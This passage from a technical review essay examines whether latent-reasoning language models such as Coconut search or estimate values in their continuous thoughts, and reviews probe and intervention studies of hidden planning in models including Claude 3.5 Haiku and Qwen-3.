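They found a similar pattern across the test set. After the first thought, the model usually spread its probability over several categories, and after the second it concentrated more on one. Near the end of the graph, it gave high probabilities to categories that led to the answer and low ones to those that did not, but it distinguished the two groups less clearly farther from the end. Hao and colleagues conclude that early steps are hard to evaluate, so a model does better if it waits to commit to a path until it is closer to the end. Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*,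 accepted the result as a clear indication of breadth-first search, though he found Coconut's benchmark scores underwhelming.

However, a model that worked backwards from the two possible answers would produce much the same pattern. It would need only one lookup to find a category next to an answer but several to find one next to Alex, so its early predictions would be less certain. The spread of probability is also weak evidence of search, because any uncertain predictor spreads its probability. A model that gives "stove" 0.30 and "counter" 0.25 isn't necessarily exploring both options. To search, the model would have to represent several candidate steps in one hidden state, which is called superposition, and then extend those candidates in its next thought.

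### How much the thoughts improved accuracy

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. "Staged removal" means training that gradually removes the written steps.

| Training | Before the answer, the model produces or reads | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written solutions | A written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Answers only | Nothing | 76.7 | 16.5 |
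| Answers only | Pause tokens | 75.9 | 16.4 |
| Answers only | Continuous thoughts | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Staged removal | Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Staged removal | Pause tokens | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Staged removal | Nothing | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Token-by-token removal (iCoT) | Nothing | 98.2 | 30.0 |

Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA by almost 20 points and generated about 14 tokens per problem instead of 49. But the continuous thoughts account for very little of this gain. A model trained by removing the written reasoning steps in stages, without adding continuous thoughts, reached 95.5%. Replacing the thoughts with pause tokens lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which is within the measurement error. iCoT, an older method that uses no continuous thoughts, scored highest. When Hao and colleagues kept the thoughts but dropped the stages, accuracy fell to the level of a model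 trained only on answers.

The path-star experiments suggest why removing steps helps so much. At stage 2, the first two steps are missing, so the model has to find the start of the third step from the question, as in teacherless training, instead of looking it up in the previous step. This would explain why all the staged versions succeeded, with or without thoughts, but Hao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

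The thoughts did help on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with pause tokens, though 9 points lower than written reasoning. These problems mostly require a series of calculations, with few alternative routes to explore, so the evidence for search comes from the task on which the thoughts made the least difference. The benefit on GSM8k was also smaller in a larger model. Compared with answering directly, Coconut raised the score from 26.0% to 31.7% in a 3-billion-weight Llama model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% in an 8-billion-weight one.

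Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA also depends on the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, retrained GPT-2 and found a gap similar to the original, with 74.2% for written reasoning and 98.0% for Coconut. With a billion-weight Llama model, written reasoning scored 95.2% and Coconut 97.6%. Most of the original gap therefore arose because GPT-2, a small, old model, struggled with written solutions.

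Biddulph noticed that Hao and colleagues had not read the probabilities of the versions without continuous thoughts, even though those versions were almost as accurate as Coconut. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) later read them for the version with pause tokens in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. That version showed the same pattern as Coconut, with more probability on correct categories at the second step and less spread. They also trained a Coconut model on other training stages 30% of the time. This model still fed its hidden states back, but the pattern reversed, and categories at greater depth received less probability. Feeding hidden states back is therefore neither necessary for the pattern nor enough to produce it.

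### The probabilities are a policy

At stage k, the loss rewards the model for predicting how the supplied solution continues after step k. The probability of "Every rorpus" is therefore a forecast of the next written step, and these probabilities together form a policy copied from correct solutions. Biddulph describes them more accurately than the paper does, as the model's credence that each possible next step is the correct one.

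Researchers who train robots and game-playing systems use a similar method, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. The system sees a goal and a recorded situation and learns to predict the recorded action. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) uses this method as a baseline and notes that it involves no value function. The paper contrasts it with a second baseline that learns a value function by training separate networks to estimate how good each situation and action is for reaching the goal.

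Tom's problem shows how a perfect policy can differ from a perfect value function. The statements determine whether each category leads to lempus, so its value should be 1 or 0. The table lists the categories two steps from Tom and the probability that a perfect copy of the supplied solution would assign to each after two thoughts.

| Category | Value: does it lead to lempus? | Policy: probability as the next step |
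|---|---|---|
| brimpus | 1 | 1 |
| gerpus | 1 | 0 |
| fompus | 0 | 0 |
| lorpus | 0 | 0 |

Every gerpus is a brimpus, so gerpus leads to the right answer, but the supplied solution takes the shorter route. The policy gives gerpus the same probability as two dead ends.

Probabilities also have to add up to 1, so they can't match the values when more than one category leads to the answer. If two categories lead there and the solutions use each half the time, a perfect policy gives both 0.5, although both have a value of 1. This matters in ProsQA, which has an average of 1.6 shortest routes per problem. On its own, the 0.33 that the model gave lempus could mean either that it estimated a low chance of lempus leading to the answer or that it split the probability among routes it scored as equally good.

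The probabilities still carry some information about value. All the supplied solutions are correct, so if an accurate model gives a category a high probability, that category very likely leads to the answer. A low probability is much weaker evidence about whether a category leads to the answer.

### When a policy reveals a value function

One can recover values from a policy if the training data include what people did whether or not they succeeded. At the taxi driver's junction, 30 of every 100 cars turn left, and 27 of those reach the station. The other 70 turn right, and only 14 of those reach it. A model trained on this traffic and told that a car will reach the station should therefore predict a left turn with probability 27/41, or about 0.66.

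Dividing this by the share of all cars that turn left gives 0.66 / 0.30, or 2.2. The same calculation for a right turn gives 0.34 / 0.70, or 0.49. The ratio of the two results is 4.5, as is the ratio of the two values, 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying each result by 0.41, the share of all cars that reach the station, recovers the values.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, proved the general rule:

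policy given the outcome ∝ ordinary policy × value of the action

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The value here is the chance of reaching the outcome if everyone continues to behave as in the data, which may be much lower than the chance under the best possible behaviour. The rule also requires knowing how often people choose each action before the data is filtered by outcome. ProsQA doesn't provide this frequency, because it gives a correct solution to each problem rather than a record of attempts that sometimes failed. The probabilities therefore reflect both whether a route works and whether the dataset happens to use it.

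Another approach, used in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), is to assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value of the situation it leads to), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better situations. The difference in value between two situations is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, divided by β. If the model gave rorpus 0.87 and an alternative 0.05, the difference would be 2.9/β. But this method assumes that the model chooses by value, which the Coconut experiment would have to show.

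Without some such assumption, we can infer almost nothing about values from a policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function, there is a reward that makes both optimal, provided the agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly. The soft Bellman result leaves the same freedom in choosing a value function, since shifting a language model's scores can make the future value zero.

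Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that watching agents pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. In ProsQA the experimenter already knows the goal and can therefore measure the values directly.

### Testing whether the model uses values

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measures value by the agent's chance of success under its current policy. To measure value this way in Coconut, an experimenter could make the model continue from each category many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If the model nearly always succeeded from gerpus but gave gerpus a probability close to zero, that probability could not be the value of gerpus. Hao and colleagues compared the probabilities only with whether a category can lead to the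 answer, not with how often the model reaches it.

A further test is to look for values in the hidden states, separately from the model's choices. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Represented but Not Used* with three ordinary language models of 7 to 32 billion weights. In one task, a model had to cross a 5×5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. For each move, the researchers calculated the remaining distance to the goal on the map the model had seen so far. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity from a hidden state, to predict these distances.

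On 34% to 58% of the steps, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened on less than 2%. The probe also worked when an obstacle made the straight route misleading, so it measured more than how close each square was to the goal. To find out whether the model uses this information, Luo and colleagues changed the hidden states. Pushing them in the direction the probe reads had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. A second method, which reproduced the changes in the hidden states that normally accompany a difference in value, worked better. In a simulated shopping task, it raised the largest model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452.

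The same approach would suit Coconut, because ProsQA contains categories that have different values but the same probability under the policy. In Tom's problem, gerpus leads to the answer and fompus does not, but neither belongs in the supplied solution. If a probe could use the continuous thoughts to distinguish such categories in problems it had not trained on, those thoughts would contain more than a forecast of the next written step. The experimenter could then alter a thought so that brimpus no longer appeared to lead to lempus. If the problem has another route, a model that chooses its steps by value should switch to it, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that only copies the form of the solutions.

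## Later tests of whether latent reasoning searches

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can carry out the kind of breadth-first search that Hao and colleagues attributed to Coconut. Researchers have since removed, swapped and corrupted the latent thoughts of trained models to test whether these models search this way. Models that started from a pre-trained network mostly did not depend on the thoughts, while small models trained from scratch did.

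### A proof that one thought can hold many candidates

The proof concerns the same kind of problem as ProsQA. The prompt lists each connection as a source, a target and a marker. Every node has its own vector at right angles to all the others, so a sum of these vectors shows exactly which nodes' vectors were added.

In the first layer, attention copies the source and target of each connection to the position of its marker. In the second, the current thought attends to every connection whose source it already contains, and adds the target. A filter then removes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining ones equal weight. If N nodes lie within c steps of the start, the thought after c steps is

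thought = (1/√N) × (sum of the vectors of those N nodes)

On Tom's problem from the Coconut experiment, the thoughts would develop like this:

| Thoughts so far | Nodes added | Nodes held | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 7 | 0.38 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | 9 | 0.33 |

The model then compares the last thought with the two possible answers. Lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has none, so the model answers lempus.

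The number of latent thoughts needed grows only with the longest distance across the graph. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in writing takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning must take that long, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

This construction doesn't use the two destinations until the last step. The thoughts would be the same whatever the question asked about Tom, and dumpus, a dead end, has the same weight as brimpus, which leads to lempus. The construction does perform a breadth-first search, but it has no value function.

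*Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, draws the same distinction. Picking the right next step requires "global planning" over the whole graph, whereas adding every neighbour requires only "local search". Superposition lets a model succeed with local search because the model never has to choose between neighbours, and each thought only has to be consistent with the one before it.

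### How training could find this solution

Coconut's training shows the model one correct route per problem, so it is not obvious why the model would keep the alternatives. The follow-up offers an explanation based on a quantity μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to connections that start from nodes it holds. Before any rescaling, each node's weight in the next thought is

new weight = old weight + μ × (total weight of the held nodes that lead to it)

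A node gets a larger boost when several held nodes lead to it. In Tom's third thought, lorpus gets a boost from both terpus and gerpus, but lempus, the correct next step in the training solution, gets one only from brimpus. If μ were very large, lorpus would get far more weight than lempus. Zhu and colleagues proved that training therefore raises μ only to a finite value whenever the correct next node has fewer such connections than some other node. The model then gives comparable weights to several candidates because the number of connections alone doesn't identify the right one.

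In their experiment, the measured counterpart of μ rose for about 125 passes through the data and then levelled off. After learning to extend its first two thoughts, the model could also extend the third and fourth without training on them. The proof uses a simplified form of attention and assumes that all earlier thoughts are already perfect, so it explains how superposition could arise but doesn't prove that it must.

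### Taking the thoughts away

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) attributes Coconut's lead on ProsQA to exploration. It argues that training on single written solutions makes a model overconfident in one path, while latent training lets it keep alternative paths available. If exploration were the reason, Coconut should lose its lead without its latent thoughts.

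In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach tried this on GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. All four had ordinary pre-training before Coconut training on ProsQA. The researchers then deleted the thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers each model assigned a higher probability to.

| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
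|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On a larger set of 500 problems, GPT-2 got 17 right with its thoughts but wrong without them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead cut the reasoning short by inserting the closing marker after zero to five of the usual six thoughts. They tested GPT-2 and a billion-weight Llama model, each trained with Coconut and with CODI, which trains a latent reasoner to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in writing. On ProsQA and the older ProntoQA, the models could almost always give their final answer with no thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

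They also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training data. On ProsQA, answering directly was exactly as accurate as answering after Coconut's continuous thoughts, for both GPT-2 and Llama. This confirms what Hao and colleagues' comparison had suggested, that the improvement comes from the training.

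On GSM8k's arithmetic problems, by contrast, the models did need some of their thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find a correct solution in those thoughts for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, if they also allowed numbers from the question. They then looked for calculations without using the known solution, and checked each step by changing a number in the question to see whether the intermediate result changed to match. With Coconut and GPT-2, they found a complete calculation that passed every check in 67% of the correctly solved problems. Where the thoughts are useful, they seem to contain an ordinary step-by-step calculation, with no sign of a search through alternatives.

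### What the thoughts contain when the model does not need them

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted the hidden state at each reasoning position directly into token probabilities. In the pre-trained GPT-2, the final answer already had most of the probability among the categories before the first thought, and it remained the most probable category throughout. A GPT-2 model that reasoned in writing at first gave most of the probability to the correct next category, then switched to the final answer only at the last step.

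This appears to contradict Hao and colleagues' finding that Coconut's probabilities moved outwards from the person one step at a time. But they measured probabilities for the next written step. Both results can be true if the model already has the answer and can still continue a written solution when the closing marker prompts it to. In that case, the original measurements show what the model would write if interrupted, not how it reached its answer.

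### Noise, swapped thoughts and reinforcement learning

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* After the model had finished its latent reasoning, they added random noise about a hundred times as large as a typical thought, then let the model answer. The table shows accuracy on ProsQA, in percent.

| Training method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with noise | Llama | Llama with noise |
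|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 | 89.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 80.8 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 | 46.8 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | 81.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

SIM-CoT and CoLaR supervise the thoughts more strongly. SIM-CoT requires a decoder to be able to recover each written step from the matching thought, and CoLaR trains each thought to match an average over several written tokens. Only CoLaR made the models depend on their thoughts for ProsQA. Without them, its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

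Cui and colleagues conclude that strong supervision prevents shortcuts but leaves fewer alternatives. When they sampled 100 answers to each GSM8k problem, GPT-2 gave about 16 different answers on average with Coconut and about 3 with CoLaR. But the evidence for a general trade-off is weak. SIM-CoT also has strong supervision, yet its answers on ProsQA hardly depended on its latent thoughts. With Llama, CoLaR produced a slightly higher number of different answers than either CODI or SIM-CoT.

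Cui and colleagues also tested the breadth-first account on GSM8k, using a version of Coconut retrained so that it could switch to written reasoning after any number of latent thoughts. Across 100 samples, the average number of distinct next steps rose from 18.8 after one thought to 20.4 after two, then fell to 15.8 after five. They argue that a breadth-first search would have kept accumulating candidates, so the model must be discarding some. Compared with written reasoning, the 100 final answers more often included at least one correct answer, but the most common answer was correct no more often. Uncertainty without any search also produces varied samples, so these counts are weak evidence even for the limited search that they infer.

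Swapping thoughts between questions is a gentler test than adding noise, because the model still receives thoughts of a familiar kind. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 scored 60.9% with its own thoughts and 61.0% with thoughts from other questions. Swapping written reasoning lowered its score from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping latent thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%, so the latent thoughts had some influence, but less than written reasoning. The models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, and many MMLU questions test knowledge more than reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that require a search.

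Reinforcement learning rewards the final outcome, so it might teach a model to use its thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested this in chess with Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights that produced four thoughts before it explained and chose a move. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal on 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What filled the four thought positions | Before | After |
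|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed vector for every position | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of normal size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

Reinforcement learning led the model to make more legal moves, but it still played just as well with thoughts that contained nothing about the board. In a repeat with 1,000 positions after reinforcement learning, replacing the thoughts with the fixed vector or noise again made no difference, while removing them slightly reduced performance. However, the model matched a chess engine's best move only about 10% of the time, roughly what Kshirsagar expects from random legal moves, so there was probably little search to disrupt.

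A fixed vector carries no more information about the board than a row of zeros does, but only the zeros made performance drop sharply. A large drop in any of these experiments may therefore mean that the model received an input unlike anything in its training, not that it lost information it was using. This could also explain why written reasoning collapsed under the noise that Cui and colleagues applied.

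### Models trained from scratch

Zhu and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four steps, giving each node its own token. A two-layer model using Coconut was almost always right. A two-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved only about 75% of the problems, and a twelve-layer one solved about 83%. In the Coconut model, the first layer copied sources and targets to the markers, and the second attended mainly to connections from nodes the model had already reached, much as in the proof.

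Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated this kind of training and found several candidates in the thoughts. At intermediate steps, the correct next node had the most probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. When they removed the thoughts from a two-layer model, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Three further runs at each depth gave these averages:

| Layers | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without | Difference in points |
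|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 65 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% | 64 |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% | 15 |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% | 17 |

Without their latent thoughts, the shallow models scored well below chance, so they must often have given neither of the two answers or else preferred the wrong one. The unfamiliar input probably caused part of the drop, as with the zeros in chess. The pre-trained models only had to rank the two answers, so the difference between the two groups may be smaller than it looks.

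Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, using a small Coconut model of the kind Zhu and colleagues had trained. As the model produced its thoughts, probability moved from nearby nodes to more distant ones and then to the answers. Partway through, they added the most probable token to the model's input and let the latent reasoning continue. This markedly delayed progress towards the correct answer, while randomly changing the thought by a similar amount did little harm. The result is what one would expect if the model needs to keep several candidates open, but the comparison is imperfect because only the first intervention added a token to the input.

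Later thoughts sometimes replaced a correct leading answer with a wrong one, and about as often did the reverse. A breadth-first search that only added nodes would not lose an answer it had found. Chen and colleagues trained a small program to estimate when further thoughts would stop helping. On one set of arithmetic problems, stopping at the estimated point raised the accuracy of a Coconut model based on GPT-2 from 71.7% to 78.9%.

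### Why pre-trained models behave differently

One explanation is that ordinary next-token training teaches a model to concentrate probability on a single token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, equal mixtures of several tokens and measured how widely its final layer spread the probability. The spread was close to the maximum early in pre-training but shrank steadily as training continued. In a network with random weights, it stayed wide. Coconut's thoughts come from the final layer, so this tendency would make it harder for them to hold several candidates.

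However, a model can still keep several candidates after next-token training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found this in a small model they trained from scratch, first on written ProsQA solutions and then on continuous thoughts.

Depth probably matters too. A two-layer model can follow only a short chain of connections in one pass, so it has to spread a longer search over several thoughts. GPT-2 has 12 layers and may be able to reach the answer while it processes the question. The results for models trained from scratch fit this explanation. Those with 8 or 12 layers depended much less on their thoughts, and their hidden states favoured the final answer early, as in the pre-trained GPT-2. A clean comparison would start from pre-trained and untrained networks of the same depth and use the same tokens and training stages.

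Width has the opposite effect. Two-layer models with 128-number vectors scored 67.1% with thoughts and 60.6% without, while those with 768-number vectors scored 96.7% with thoughts and 32.0% without. The proof suggests this is because a vector needs enough dimensions to keep many nodes distinct. The ProsQA graphs require it to hold roughly 28 at once.

### What remains of the implicit value function

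Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut's probabilities determine which candidates it pursues. This can't explain the pre-trained models' accuracy, because they have the answer before they produce any thoughts.

The small models trained from scratch keep several candidates, which is different from estimating where each one leads. Some of their results hint at such an estimate. Zhu and colleagues' model, while producing its second thought, gave connections on the solution route an average attention score of 1.72, compared with 1.00 for all connections leading out from the most recently reached nodes. But training had rewarded the model for predicting the solution's next node, so the higher score could simply reflect a policy it had copied.

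To check, they trained another model to predict a random node at the right distance from the start. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts favoured nodes in a similar pattern, although none of the intermediate training targets pointed towards the destination. This is the best evidence so far for something like a value function. But the final stage of training still rewarded correct answers, which could have shaped the earlier thoughts. Nodes on the solution route may also differ from others in simple ways, such as how many connections lead to them. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

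Changing the destination while keeping the graph the same would help to settle this. Suppose the question becomes whether Tom is a yerpus or a scrompus. The path to yerpus runs through fompus, so a model that estimates where each candidate leads should now give more weight to fompus and less to brimpus. If the model instead searches as in the proof, its thoughts would not change.

### Telling a search from a shortcut

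The pre-trained models might find the answer by following the graph within a single pass, or they might take a shortcut by relying on a regularity in how ProsQA was generated, for instance if correct answers tended to appear in more statements than wrong ones. Cui and colleagues favour the shortcut explanation because ProsQA's problems are simple and repetitive. When they examined one answer by a Coconut model, its strongest attention went to words in the question rather than to the thoughts, which we would expect under either explanation.

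GPT-2 did much worse when trained only on answers than when trained with written steps that were removed in stages. This gives some reason to doubt that a shortcut explains everything, because a model could learn a link between the question's wording and the answer without ever seeing a solution. The steps therefore probably taught the model something about following the graph, though they might only have helped it find a shortcut that training on answers alone had missed.

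A direct test would change the correct answer while leaving the surface of the question almost unchanged. Suppose Alex is a zumpus and Tom is not, and the question includes these two statements:

- Every brimpus is a lempus.
- Every zumpus is a scrompus.

Suppose the rules "every brimpus is a lempus" and "every zumpus is a scrompus" swap endings, so that every brimpus is a scrompus and every zumpus is a lempus. Each name still appears as often as before and in the same kinds of position, but Tom, who is a brimpus, is now a scrompus instead of a lempus. A model that follows the connections should change its answer, while one that relies on how often or where the names appear should not. If the answer changes, experimenters could look for brimpus in the hidden states of the model's middle layers and replace it with zumpus, to test whether the model uses brimpus as an intermediate step.

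For the small models that depend on their thoughts, swapping the thoughts would be more informative than removing them. An experimenter could give the model the same graph and the same two possible answers, but replace its thoughts about Tom with those it produced when asked about Alex. If the search happens in the thoughts, the model should give the correct answer for Alex, and an unfamiliar input could not explain such a specific mistake.

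## Plans found inside ordinary language models

Ordinary language models compute a hidden state at every token, and any of those states could contain a plan, even though these models produce no continuous thoughts. Researchers look for plans with probes and interventions, the same tools that Luo and colleagues used to look for values.

Suppose a model has read the first line of a couplet, which ends in "night", and is about to write the second. To use a probe, a researcher records the model's hidden state at this point in a thousand couplets, along with the last word of each second line, and trains a small program to predict the word from the state. If the program also works on new couplets, the state contains information about the ending before the model writes any of the line. To intervene, the researcher copies the hidden state from the "night" couplet to the same point in a couplet whose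 first line ends in "pain". If the model then ends the second line with "light" instead of "rain", it must be using something in that state to choose the rhyme.

### What probes find before the first word

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on eight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using the hidden states from just before each model began its answer. The probes had to predict six properties of the answer:

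- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a math problem
- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which of five options the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth

The probes beat chance on all six, including on questions from datasets they had not trained on. Within a model family, they predicted length and animal better for larger models. But when Dong and colleagues prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length, and the instruction-trained models' estimates were only slightly better.

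Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans part of its answer as soon as it has read the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that text can be predictable without being planned. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many of the numbers to come, but the model only has to keep adding two. The same objection applies to several of the six properties. A request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for a date, so a probe can predict length from the kind of request alone. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be wrong may only be detecting hard questions.

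A hidden state can also contain information that the model never uses. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether what their probes found influences the answer, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. They first confirmed that a probe could predict the animal. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which both studies used, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among four animals. They then replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one.

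The model could still read the rest of the prompt, so the information that determines the animal may be spread over several tokens. But the stories showed little sign of a plan. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and almost any animal could follow "small, curious".

Probes also do much worse at predicting the exact words of ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on a varied collection of documents and found that, eight tokens ahead, the probes predicted no better than a guess based on word frequency.

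### The rabbit in Claude's couplet

The best-known evidence of a hidden plan comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate part of Claude's computation with 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers can trace which features contributed to a word Claude produced, then strengthen or suppress those features in Claude itself.

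Researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the second line began. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had in turn activated features for the two candidate words. The researchers had expected Claude to write most of the line before looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

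When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed more than the last word because, in the original line, the "rabbit" features had also made Claude more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to "a starving rabbit" but not to "a powerful habit".

The researchers could also insert a word of their own. Activating a feature for "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it", raised the chance that the line would end in "green". The intervention worked only at the newline token. In 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit.

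These results meet the definition of planning, because Claude represents a later word in advance and chooses earlier words that lead up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" is the more important experiment, because it shows that Claude was already writing towards a word of its own. Inserting "green" shows that Claude can also write towards a word that someone else has chosen.

How often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans this way is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. They say their methods give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the poem as proof that the mechanism exists, without claiming that it is common. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so we cannot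 tell from this study whether next-token prediction alone taught it to plan.

### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme result into a general test. By their definition, a model has a latent plan only if it contains a representation of a later word or idea. That representation must cause the model both to produce the word or idea (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

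For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, because the model could predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital.

"Someone who handles financial records is" gives a model more reason to plan backwards. The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions like this one, of which 105 called for "an". In a second task, a model read that there were 5 dogs and 4 left, and had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family:

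| Weights | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less than half the time |
| 8 billion | More often, but under 80% | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% | Always |

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the descriptions. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when it was needed.

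Even when given the wrong verb, the small models still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number when they reached it, but they failed to use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

To find out how the larger models succeed, Hanna and Ameisen traced their features with transcoders. In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". These activated other features that made the model write "an". To test this explanation, the researchers switched off the features for the planned word in cases where a model had chosen the article correctly, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied those features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", presumably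 because a model can write "a" by default.

Boosting the features for the planned word also improved the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they had part of the mechanism. Far fewer of these features were active when the models failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for "accountant" promote the token "an" directly because they resemble it. When they changed those features while holding all the others fixed, the effect mostly disappeared, so the influence passes through intermediate features. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but that is harder to believe of "is 1 dog", where the same kind of mechanism appeared.

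Pre-training alone seems to be enough for the article task. The base versions of the Qwen-3 models, which had no instruction training, chose "an" slightly more often than the finished versions at sizes of 1.7 billion weights and above. They did much worse at choosing "is", probably because that task involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises. Hanna and Ameisen compared the base models' answers without tracing their features, but the result suggests that next-token prediction can teach a model to look one word past the next one.

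The ability does not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, but even the 14-billion-parameter model chose "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that needed it. The researchers found few features for the planned noun in the Spanish task, and changing them had little effect. They had more success with Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word follows a number, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the second noun's measure word 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, though they had only ten sentences to test.

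### Qwen-3 looks up the rhyme late

Choosing "an" requires looking ahead only to the word that follows it, so Hanna and Ameisen also gave the models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

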